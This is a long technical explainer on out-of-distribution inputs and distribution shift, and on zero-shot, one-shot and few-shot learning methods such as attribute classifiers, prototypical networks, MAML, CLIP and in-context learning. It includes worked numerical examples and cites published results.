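# Out-of-distribution behaviour of AI systems and zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot learning

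## What out-of-distribution inputs are, and what zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot mean

Machine-learning models generalise from examples. The developers of an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "horse" to a picture, train it on many labelled pictures and then measure its error on others they held back. This error predicts how well the classifier will perform on new pictures in use only if those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. An input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD), and models often fail on such inputs in ways their test scores do not predict.

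Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot learning let a model handle a class or task for which it has no labelled examples, one, or a handful. They overlap with out-of-distribution behaviour because an input can be unfamiliar when its class is missing from the training data. Inputs can also be unfamiliar in other ways, and people can easily mistake a good zero-shot score for evidence that a model copes with all of them.

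### The training distribution and its support

Statisticians describe a source of examples by a probability distribution. If x stands for an input and y for its correct label, P(x, y) is the probability of drawing that pair. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here P(x) is how often the input x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely the label y is, given x. The training distribution is the P that developers assume their training examples come from. Nobody observes P itself, so nobody can compute the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) over it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shifts in language data, explains that training instead minimises the average loss over a finite sample.

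The support of a distribution is the region where it puts any probability. For a classifier trained only on daytime photographs, a horse lying on its back is probably inside the support but rare, while an infrared image is outside it. The difference matters because training data constrain a model's answers only where there are data. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes an experiment in which several neural networks were trained only on the input values 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently in between, where the training distribution had no support. Built-in symmetries can make a network predictable outside the support too. For example, a network whose design ignores the position of an object will treat a shifted picture predictably even if no training picture had the object there.

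Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution P(x, y) and the distribution in use, Q(x, y). For example, a company might train a translation system mostly on news articles and then use it on social media comments, which contain far more informal language. This definition is too broad if taken literally. The thesis gives the example of a yes/no task in which Q swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for every input, which counts as a shift even though the two tasks contradict each other. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that the type and degree of a shift must be stated, because no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

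### Kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x), the frequency or appearance of inputs | P(y \| x), the right answer for each input | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label | P(y), how common each label is | P(x \| y), what each class looks like | A disease spreads, but its symptoms do not change |
| Concept | P(y \| x), the right answer | P(x), the inputs | A second translator, with different conventions, marks the same sentences |
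| Semantic | The set of classes | Possibly everything about the old classes | A system trained to recognise cars receives a picture of a bicycle |

These shifts call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more. This can correct for a change in how often familiar inputs occur, but not for inputs outside the support of P, where P(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Under concept shift, the old labels have become wrong, so developers need new ones.

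Papers do not all use the names in the table the same way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), the source of the bicycle example, uses "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, as most work on images does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts both label shift and concept shift as semantic shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift by the relationship between input and target. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, counts new classes as a form of covariate shift. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

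### Why an average test score hides the problem

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of common inputs and 30% of rare ones, and rare inputs make up 5% of the test set. Its total error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

Now suppose that in use the rare inputs make up 60% of the total. The error becomes

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8%

The model and its error on each group stay the same, and only the mix of groups changes. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) writes total error as this kind of weighted sum. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives that, for two groups, the change in error equals the change in the rare group's share times the gap between the two group errors. In the example, that is 0.55 × 28, or 15.4 percentage points. With more than two groups, the change is at most the total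 share that moves between groups times the gap between the best and worst groups' errors.

A classifier that errs on 3.4% of common inputs and 3.4% of rare ones would get the same test score, but the move to 60% would not change its error rate. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, the uneven classifier makes 34 mistakes, and the average doesn't show that 15 of them fall on the 50 rare pictures. A distribution shift can also lower the error rate, which would drop to 2% for this classifier if the rare inputs vanished from use.

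Models often do much worse on groups that are poorly represented in the training data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 20 algorithms to train more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets from vision, language and healthcare. They found that existing remedies help under some types of shift but not others.

The training objective is part of the cause. A shortcut feature, such as a grassy background, may agree with the correct label in the common group and contradict it in the rare one. If the common group makes up 95% of the data and the labels are balanced, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, so using it can help a model minimise average error. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation* proves that, in this setting, the rare group's error minus the common group's error never shrinks as the common group's share rises.

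This example is also mild, because both groups lie inside the support, so a careful tester could report their errors separately. If the test set contains no infrared images, the test does not measure the error on them.

### Unfamiliar to what, and by how much

Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the data the model was trained on. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, which one should expect to fail when tested on drawings of dogs. If the developers had trained it on drawings instead, the photographs would be out-of-distribution.

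An input can be new without being out-of-distribution. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent (a program that chooses actions) that is trained to reach goals only on the black squares of a chessboard, then tested on the white ones. Every test goal is new, but each lies between familiar ones, so the agent can succeed by interpolating. For a harder test, the paper places the training goals towards the centre of the map and the test goals towards the edge, so the agent has to extrapolate.

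Some researchers have therefore replaced the yes/no label with grades. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish in-distribution images, images of familiar classes with a changed appearance, "near" OOD images and "far" OOD images. They also report that researchers disagree about whether a changed appearance alone makes an image OOD. People who build OOD detectors, which flag inputs a model should not try to classify, mostly use "OOD" to mean that the label is new. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". People who study accuracy under distribution shift would call the same picture OOD, at least if the training pictures were sharp.

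Large models add a complication because developers train them in stages on different data. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, might use text from across the web, and a later stage might use instructions paired with good responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that a coding request in an odd format can resemble the pretraining data but not the instruction data. The model then fails to follow the instruction even though it has the relevant knowledge. They add that developers often don't disclose their pretraining data, in which case outsiders can't compare an input with the training distribution.

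### What counts as a shot

A shot is one labelled example of the new class or task. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (2024) defines the standard set-up for images, in which the model first trains on base classes with plentiful labels. It then receives a support set, which contains K labelled examples of each of N new classes that were not among the base classes. (This is unrelated to the support of a distribution.) The model must then label further pictures of the new classes. For example, learning to recognise five new animals from one photograph each is a "5-way 1-shot" problem. One-shot learning is the case K = 1, and few-shot learning covers small values above that. A few-shot learner therefore has few examples of the new classes, but it has usually trained on many examples of other classes.

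With K = 0, the model has no examples of the class and must identify it from other information. *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) defines the problem as predicting labels that were omitted from the training set, using a knowledge base of the labels' properties. The usual illustration is a model trained on horses but not zebras that can identify a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

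Early tests made this easier than it sounds by assuming that every test picture showed one of the new classes, so the model never had to choose between "zebra" and "horse". *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) argues for a "generalised" version that includes both old and new classes, since the old ones are often the most common objects in the world. Some published results were also flawed because the supposedly unseen classes had been part of pretraining, as Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) pointed out in *Zero-Shot Learning*.

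The meaning of the terms changed around 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, defines them by the number of examples in the prompt (the text that a user gives the model). A zero-shot prompt might read "Translate English to French", followed by the word "cheese". A one-shot prompt adds a worked example, such as "sea otter" with its French translation, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's tests. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed in all three cases. Adapting to a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The paper explicitly extends "zero-shot"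 from unseen classes to unseen datasets.

The older definition of zero-shot requires that the training data contain no labelled examples of the class being tested, such as zebras, while the newer one requires only that the prompt contain no examples. A model that translates "cheese" into French without an example in the prompt may therefore have processed a vast number of French translations in pretraining. In a footnote, the GPT-3 paper describes its terms as "agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task or recognises a pattern from training. Current glossaries tend to combine the two senses. Stanford HAI's *What is Zero-Shot Learning?*, for example, covers tasks and categories that a model "has never been explicitly trained on", which leaves open whether the model encountered them incidentally in its training data.

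### Four animals

Take a classifier trained on daytime photographs of horses and tigers, and give it four new pictures.

| | Daytime photograph | Infrared image |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | In-distribution | Covariate shift: familiar class, unfamiliar kind of image |
| **Zebra** | Semantic shift: new class, familiar kind of image | Both shifts at once |

An ordinary test set measures how well a model recognises horses photographed in daytime. Researchers invented zero-shot learning for cases like a zebra photographed in daytime, where the class is missing from the training photographs. Given the description "a horse with stripes", the model can recognise the zebra by combining the shape it learned from horses with the stripes it learned from tigers.

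A description of a horse doesn't help the classifier recognise the infrared horse, because it already has a label for horses and many examples of them. Its training images didn't show how a horse's shape appears in infrared. The infrared zebra poses the same problem and also belongs to a new class. The description of a zebra is still true, but the model learned to find stripes in daylight images and may not be able to find them in infrared.

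In *Towards Recognizing Unseen Categories in Unseen Domains*, Mancini, Akata and colleagues (2020) drew up almost the same grid, with new animals on one side and new visual styles, such as paintings, on the other. They note that standard zero-shot learning assumes the same styles in training and testing. To test both changes together, they took about 600,000 images in six styles, trained models on 300 classes in five of the styles, and tested them on 45 other classes in the sixth. A plain zero-shot method averaged 19.4% accuracy and their own method 20.7%, compared with about 2% for guessing.

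They report no score for the same 45 classes in a familiar style, so the averages can't show how much of the error comes from the change of style. Comparing the scores across styles is more informative, because the 45 classes stay the same. Their method reached 27.6% on clip art and 9.9% on quick doodles. *Zero Shot Domain Generalization* (Maniyar, K J and colleagues, 2020) posed the combined problem in the same year and also treated it as harder than a change of style alone.

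Shots address the new class or task, and can help with an unfamiliar kind of input only if they include examples of that kind. Three labelled infrared pictures of zebras would give the classifier some information about infrared, though it would have to process them with features it learned from daylight pictures. Broad pretraining can also change which of the four cases a picture belongs to. A model like CLIP may well have been trained on infrared pictures of animals, which would make the infrared zebra less unfamiliar to it. If the developer keeps the pretraining data private, an outsider cannot tell which case applies to a given picture.

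## How zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot methods work

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "zebra" unless its developers put "zebra" on the list. Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot methods work around this limit in two stages. During training, the model learns an ability that it can apply to new classes, such as detecting stripes or telling whether two pictures show the same kind of thing. Later, a user supplies a little information about a new class, and the model combines it with what it learned in training.

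| Method | What the user supplies for a new class or task | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A list of properties, such as stripes and hooves | No |
| Comparison (Siamese, matching and prototypical networks) | One or a few labelled pictures | No |
| Fast fine-tuning (MAML) | One or a few labelled examples | Yes, in a few steps |
| Shared image and text embeddings (CLIP) | A written class name | No |
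| In-context learning (GPT-3) | An instruction, some examples or both, in the prompt | No |

Because the methods carry over different things, they also differ in what has to stay the same between training and use.

### Zero-shot classification by attributes

An attribute is a property that many classes share, such as having stripes or living in water. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009), Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training pictures. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, contains 30,475 images of 50 animals, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). It includes a table that gives each animal a value for each of 85 attributes. People fill in the table once per animal rather than once per picture, so adding an animal takes only one new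 row.

The main method, direct attribute prediction, has three steps:

1. Train a separate detector for each attribute on pictures of the seen classes (those with training pictures). The stripe detector, for example, might learn from tigers, which have stripes, and horses, which don't.
2. Run every detector on a new picture to get the probability that each attribute is present.
3. For each candidate animal, multiply the probabilities of the attribute values in its row of the table, and choose the animal with the largest product.

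Suppose the detectors give a picture a probability of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for a mane. If an animal lacks an attribute, its row uses one minus that attribute's probability.

| | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Horse | 0.1 (absent) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.056 |
| Tiger | 0.9 | 0.2 (absent) | 0.3 (absent) | 0.054 |

The method answers "zebra", although none of the detectors trained on a zebra. The full rule, as Xian and colleagues write it, also divides by how common each attribute value is among the training classes:

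f(x) = the class c with the largest ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for class c. The division gives more weight to a match on a rare attribute. If each attribute occurs in half of the training classes, the division doesn't affect the ranking in the table.

In lecture slides that share the paper's title, *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Gao (2016) reports 40.5% accuracy for the method on ten unseen animals. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary classifier trained on pictures of those animals reached 65.9%. An indirect version, which first estimates how much a picture resembles each seen animal and then infers its attributes from those animals' rows, reached 27.8%.

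The method's prior knowledge comes from the table that people wrote and the detectors trained on other animals. The detectors can fail even when the table is correct, as with the infrared zebra. A stripe detector trained on tigers may partly respond to orange fur, and would then give zebras a low score. Zebras and horses differ only in stripes in this example, so the method picks "horse" whenever the stripe probability is below 0.5. If an infrared camera lowers it to 0.1, the two products swap, giving 0.504 for horse and 0.056 for zebra. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the detectors' errors as independent, but an unfamiliar kind of image can cause errors in many detectors at once.

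Later methods learn one score for how well a picture and a class description fit together. The simplest form is

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is a list of image features, φ(y) is the list of attribute values for class y, and training sets the matrix W. When Xian and colleagues compared methods on Animals with Attributes, one of this kind, called ALE, reached 59.9% and direct attribute prediction 44.1%. These figures come from a split in which none of the test animals had been used to pretrain the image features. On the older, standard split, where six of the ten test animals had been, the scores were 78.6% and 57.1%. The two splits test different animals, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

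Most classes don't have a table of attributes. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, Xian and colleagues instead used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from how words occur in Wikipedia. After training on 1,000 classes, the best method reached 9.3% on the 1,509 classes most closely related to them and 1.0% on all of the 20,000 or so classes not used in training. Guessing would give less than 0.1% in both cases. The drop could come from the weaker relationship to the training classes or from the longer list of possible answers. In a comparison between two lists of equal length, the same method scored 15.8% on the 500 classes with the most images and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest, which tend to be narrower categories.

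### Bias towards classes seen in training

In the worked example, the zebra ranked above two animals from the training data. Real systems usually failed at this when researchers first tested it. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* reports that direct attribute prediction identified 51.1% of pictures of unseen animals when it could choose only among the ten unseen animals. When it could also choose among the 40 seen animals, its accuracy on unseen animals fell to 2.4%. Its accuracy on seen animals fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. On the newer split, Xian and colleagues measured 0.0% on unseen animals and 88.7% on seen ones.

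The bias arises because the model learns to give "horse" a high score for horses but is never penalised for answering "horse" when shown a zebra, since the training data contain no zebras. In the indirect version of the method, the bias can be calculated. Suppose the model rates a picture of a zebra as 60% horse and 40% tiger. The picture then gets a probability of 0.4 for stripes, 0.6 for no stripes, and 0.6 each for hooves and a mane. The product for horse is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the product for zebra is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, so the method answers "horse".

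*An Empirical Study* proposes a correction called calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class. If "horse" is a seen class scoring 0.60 and "zebra" is an unseen class scoring 0.45, setting γ to 0.2 lowers "horse" to 0.40, so the model predicts "zebra". However, it would also label a picture of a real horse "zebra" if the two scores were the same. A large γ therefore helps the model recognise unseen classes but makes it miss more seen ones, and a very large γ stops it from predicting seen classes at all. One can read γ as a prior belief about how often new classes turn up, so a value that works in testing can be wrong in use if new classes become more or less common.

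Because of this trade-off, Xian and colleagues combine the two accuracies with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. On the original Animals with Attributes images, the best method identified 16.8% of unseen animals and 76.1% of seen ones. The ordinary average of these two accuracies is 46.5%, while their harmonic mean is 27.5%.

Another remedy is to decide first whether a picture shows a seen or an unseen class, and then choose only among classes of that kind. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) describes versions that treat unseen classes as out-of-distribution relative to the seen ones. In Xian and colleagues' tests, adding such a step to one method raised its accuracy on unseen animals from 0.9% to 8.4% and lowered its accuracy on seen animals from 87.6% to 86.9%. This kind of zero-shot learning depends on OOD detection, so a mistake by the detector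 can lead to a wrong answer. Even if horses are a seen class, an infrared picture of a horse may look unfamiliar enough to be counted as unseen, and the system can then no longer answer "horse".

### One-shot and few-shot classification by comparison

Attribute methods need someone to describe what distinguishes a class. With one labelled picture of each new class, a system can instead compare a new picture with the labelled ones. Comparing pixels works badly because two drawings of the same letter can differ in most of their pixels. Researchers therefore train a network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the picture a position in a space. The aim is to place pictures of the same class close together, even if the class is new.

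A Siamese network learns its embedding by training on pairs of pictures to tell whether both show the same class. To classify a picture from a set of new classes, the network embeds it and the labelled examples, then gives it the label of the nearest labelled example. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, tested this method on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. With one example each of 20 new characters, comparing pixels gave 26.7% accuracy, comparing the features of an ordinary classifier gave 69.5%, and a Siamese network gave 88.0%.

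Their own method, the matching network, reached 93.8%. It rests on the principle that training should resemble the test. A Siamese network practises on pairs but then has to choose among 20 characters. A matching network practises on episodes, which are small imitations of the few-shot test:

1. Pick a few classes at random from the training data.
2. Draw a support set with one or a few labelled pictures of each class, and a separate batch of query pictures from the same classes.
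3. Have the network label the queries by comparing them with the support set, and adjust its weights to reduce the errors.
4. Repeat with other classes.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how the training program reassigns the labels at random after each update, so label 3 might stand for cats in one episode and lorries in the next. The network then can't memorise which label belongs to which kind of picture and has to use the support set.

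To label a query x, a matching network gives each support picture xᵢ a weight that depends on how similar the two embeddings are:

a(x, xᵢ) = exp(c(x, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(c(x, xⱼ))

Here c is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The formula is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability of each label is the total weight of the support pictures with that label.

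Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified this by summarising each class as one point. The prototype of class k is the mean of its embedded support pictures:

cₖ = (1 / |Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the pictures in Sₖ

Here Sₖ is the set of support pictures of class k, and f is the embedding network. If three pictures of zebras land at (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), the prototype is (2, 5). A softmax over negative distances then gives the probability of each class:

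p(y = k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

The distance d is usually the squared Euclidean distance. On miniImageNet, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, prototypical networks reached 49.4% accuracy when choosing among five new classes with one example of each, and 68.2% with five. Matching networks reached 43.4% and 51.1%, and guessing would give 20%. With one example per class, the mean is that example, so the two methods differ only in the distance they use. The 6-point gap in the one-shot test must therefore come from the distance and the details of training. Snell and colleagues trained with 30 classes per episode for this test and found that harder episodes improved accuracy.

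Comparison methods assume that the features that separate the training classes also separate the new ones. Vinyals and colleagues tested this by using their network trained on Omniglot to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. With one example of each of the ten digits, its accuracy was 72%, well below its 93.8% on 20 new Omniglot characters, even though choosing among ten classes should be easier. In another test, they compared pictures using the features of Inception, an ordinary image classifier, on five-way one-shot problems from ImageNet. Accuracy was 87.6% when the classes held out of training were chosen at random and 59.8% when they were all the dog classes. Part of this drop may be because dog breeds look alike.

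Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured the effect more directly in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* They trained matching, prototypical and relation networks (a related method that learns the comparison itself) on eight datasets of handwriting, music notation, medical images and photographs. Pretraining on other classes from the same dataset, as is usual in benchmarks, raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points over no pretraining, while pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.8 points. The gap was only 2 to 3 points for the two sets of ordinary photographs, but larger for specialised material such as old manuscripts. When the networks had to choose among 20 classes of photographs, pretraining on a different dataset made them less accurate than no pretraining. Standard few-shot scores therefore depend on having many labelled images similar to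 the target images, which someone working with a rare kind of image probably lacks.

### Confident answers far from every prototype

The softmax has a weakness that matters for out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose an input lies at squared distances of 100 and 104 from two prototypes, while ordinary members of either class lie within about 5 of their own prototype. The input is far from both, yet the probability of the nearer class is

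e⁻¹⁰⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰⁰ + e⁻¹⁰⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 98%

An input at squared distances of 0 and 4, exactly on top of the first prototype, gets the same 98%. Only the difference between the distances counts. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance in a way that explains this:

−‖f(x) − cₖ‖² = −f(x)ᵀf(x) + 2cₖᵀf(x) − cₖᵀcₖ

The term −f(x)ᵀf(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax.

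Confidence can rise as an input moves away from everything familiar. If two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 2, an input at 0.5 has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25, which gives the nearer class a probability of 88%. An input at −10 has squared distances of 100 and 144, which gives the nearer class a probability of almost 100%.

The softmax divides all the probability among the classes in the support set, so the method cannot indicate that a query belongs to none of them. *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2020) calls the harder problem few-shot open-set recognition, in which a system must label the queries that belong to those classes and reject the rest.

 

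According to *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, existing systems mostly compute a score for each class and reject a query if all its scores fall below a threshold. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a version for prototypical networks that uses the distance before the softmax discards it. With a threshold of 20, the system would accept the input at distances of 0 and 4 and reject the one at 100 and 104. This works only if the network embeds unfamiliar inputs far from the prototypes. If it embeds an infrared zebra close to the horse prototype, a distance threshold will not reject it.

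### Few-shot learning by fast fine-tuning

One can also retrain the network on the support set instead of comparing pictures. But a large network can fit five pictures in many ways, most of which don't help it classify a sixth. When Vinyals and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary classifier on miniImageNet, its accuracy went from 36.6% to 36.2% with one example per class, and from 46.0% to 52.2% with five.

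*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method, known as MAML, that prepares a network for this kind of retraining. It trains the starting weights so that a few steps of fine-tuning on a new task will work well. Training has two nested loops, which *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) writes compactly. The inner loop adapts the starting weights θ to one task Tᵢ by taking a step of size α that reduces the loss L:

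θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(Tᵢ; θ)

The outer loop changes the starting weights to reduce the average loss after adaptation:

choose θ to minimise the average over tasks of L(Tᵢ; θᵢ)

In few-shot classification, the inner loop uses a task's support set and the outer loop uses further labelled examples from the same task. The outer loop's gradient depends on how a change in θ affects the result of the inner step, so computing it means differentiating through the inner loop's gradient.

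A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the effect. Suppose task A has the loss θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the loss 4(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 8, because the same error adds four times as much loss on B. One inner step with α = 0.1 covers 20% of the distance to the best weight for A and 80% for B, whose loss is steeper. When the model can take that step on each task, the best starting point becomes θ = 2, nearer to the task that is slower to learn. After one step from there, the two losses add up to 12.8, compared with 41.6 after one step from 8.

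MAML's prior knowledge is this starting point, which suits tasks like those used in training. It can make the result worse on a different task. If a third task has the loss (θ − 50)², one step from θ = 2 reaches only 11.6, while one step from the ordinary starting point reaches 16.4. More steps would eventually get to 50, but with a real network and a handful of examples, they also bring back the risk of overfitting.

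Fine-tuning has an advantage under distribution shift because the support set contains examples of the new kind of input, and training on them can change how the network processes such input. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues pretrained their comparison networks on one dataset and fine-tuned them on a support set from another. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.8 points with one example per class and by 10.2 points with ten. When they pretrained on the same dataset as the support set, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about half a point with one example and raised it by 3.2 points with ten. These networks did not use MAML, so the results concern fine-tuning in general.

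### Zero-shot classification with image and text embeddings

CLIP replaces the table of attributes with ordinary captions. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in the same space. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey of such models, describe how developers train them. CLIP's training data were 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. The training program takes a batch of B pairs and compares every image with every text. The loss for matching images to texts is

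L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·μᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·μⱼ / τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the embedding of image i, μⱼ is the embedding of text j, and τ is a learned number called the temperature. A smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity. The loss is low when each image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second loss does the same from texts to images, and training minimises the average of the two. *Zero-Shot Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, gives the batch size as about 32,000, so the model has to match each image to its caption from among about 32,000 candidates.

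To build a classifier, a user needs only a list of class names:

1. Put each name into a template, such as "A photo of a zebra".
2. Embed each sentence with the text encoder. The slides describe using several templates per class and averaging the results.
3. Embed the picture with the image encoder, compute its cosine similarity to each class, divide by τ and apply a softmax.

The text embeddings serve the same purpose as prototypes. Snell and colleagues had already built a zero-shot version of their method this way, using a second network to turn a description of each class into its prototype. CLIP applies the idea to text from the web, so nobody has to prepare a description for each class.

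Zero-shot classification that applies a softmax to image-text similarities can also give high confidence to a picture that matches none of the labels. Suppose the only labels are "A photo of a zebra" and "A photo of a horse", a picture has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to them, and the temperature τ is 0.01. The probability of "zebra" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. A picture of a bicycle with similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 would get the same 99.3%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two similarities.

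CLIP's prior knowledge consists of associations between words and appearances, learned from captioned pictures on the web. The method works only if the pictures it is given resemble those pictures and the class names mean what they mean in the captions. A factory's part number may be a good label for its engineers, but it gives the text encoder little information about what the part looks like. Li and colleagues report that models of this kind struggle with satellite images and with fine distinctions between similar classes. They also point out that training captions usually contain more visual detail than a template with a class name, and that this mismatch lowers accuracy on specialised tasks. One remedy is to replace the template's fixed words with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures, which turns the zero-shot method into a few-shot one. Benchmarks are needed to measure how well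 CLIP keeps its accuracy when the style of the pictures changes.

### Few-shot learning from a prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, and in-context learning applies this ability to the prompt. The worked examples affect the answer only because the model processes them along with the new input.

According to *Zero-Shot Generalization*, a prompt can convey the relevant context, the set of possible labels, the format of the answer and how inputs correspond to outputs. For example, a prompt with four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", shows that the inputs are reviews, that there are two possible answers and that each answer is one word. It also contains some evidence about which reviews count as positive, but a model that learned to judge reviews in pretraining may not need it. An improvement from zero-shot to few-shot accuracy is therefore weak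 evidence that a model has learned a new rule from the examples.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of network whose attention layers use softmax weights to combine information from earlier words, much as a matching network uses them to combine the labels in its support set. A transformer could in principle label a new input by copying the labels of similar examples in the prompt, but it would have to learn this procedure in pretraining, whereas matching networks have it built in.

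Another way to understand in-context learning is as inference about which task the prompt calls for. On this reading, pretraining exposes the model to many tasks, such as translating, summarising and copying, because web text contains instances of them. The examples in the prompt then change how probable each task T is:

P(T | examples) ∝ P(T) × P(example 1 | T) × P(example 2 | T) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(T) reflects how common the task was in pretraining. The model's answer is an average of the answers each task would give, weighted by these probabilities.

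Suppose translation into French was three times as common in pretraining as copying a word, and the first example in the prompt is "table → table". The French word for "table" is also "table", so the example fits both tasks equally well and the odds stay at 3 to 1 in favour of translation. The second example is "dog → chien". If this output has a probability of 0.9 under translation and 0.001 under copying, the odds rise to 2,700 to 1. The model will now almost certainly translate the next word, using French it learned in pretraining.

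On this reading, a rare task can still become the most probable one if the examples favour it strongly enough. A task that was a million times less common than another becomes equally probable after six examples that each fit it ten times better. A task with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero however many examples the user adds. The difficult cases are tasks such as combining familiar steps in an order that never occurred in pretraining. The formula doesn't determine whether such a task has a prior above zero, because that depends on how the network generalises from its training data.

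Developers can also train a model to follow a task description without examples. In instruction tuning, as *Zero-Shot Generalization* describes it, they rephrase many datasets as instructions, train the model on some of the tasks and test it on others. This resembles episodic training, with whole tasks in place of classes. A good score on the held-out tasks shows that the model can follow new instructions of a similar kind, though pretraining may already have covered those tasks.

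## What theory proves about behaviour outside the training data

Suppose a program has to learn a rule from three examples: the input 0 has the output 0, 1 has the output 1, and 2 has the output 2. The obvious rule is f(x) = x, but every rule of the form

f(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also fits, whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At x = 10 the added term is 720c, so the rule gives 10 if c = 0, 730 if c = 1 and −710 if c = −1. More examples at 0, 1 and 2 would not help anyone choose between these rules. A test set drawn from the same three inputs would not help either, since every rule gets a perfect score on it.

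Statisticians call a quantity like c non-identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine it. The same problem is larger for neural networks because they can represent a vast range of functions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this flexibility alone would allow a network to behave arbitrarily outside the support of its training distribution. In practice, the training procedure narrows the possibilities. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it reaches some of the functions that fit the data much more readily than others. The network's design and training procedure therefore determine its behaviour where there are no data, and theorists can work out that behaviour for simple networks.

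### Why confidence can grow with distance

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a component that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions and computes a linear formula within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any classifier of this type becomes almost certain of some class as an input moves far enough away. The proof has three steps:

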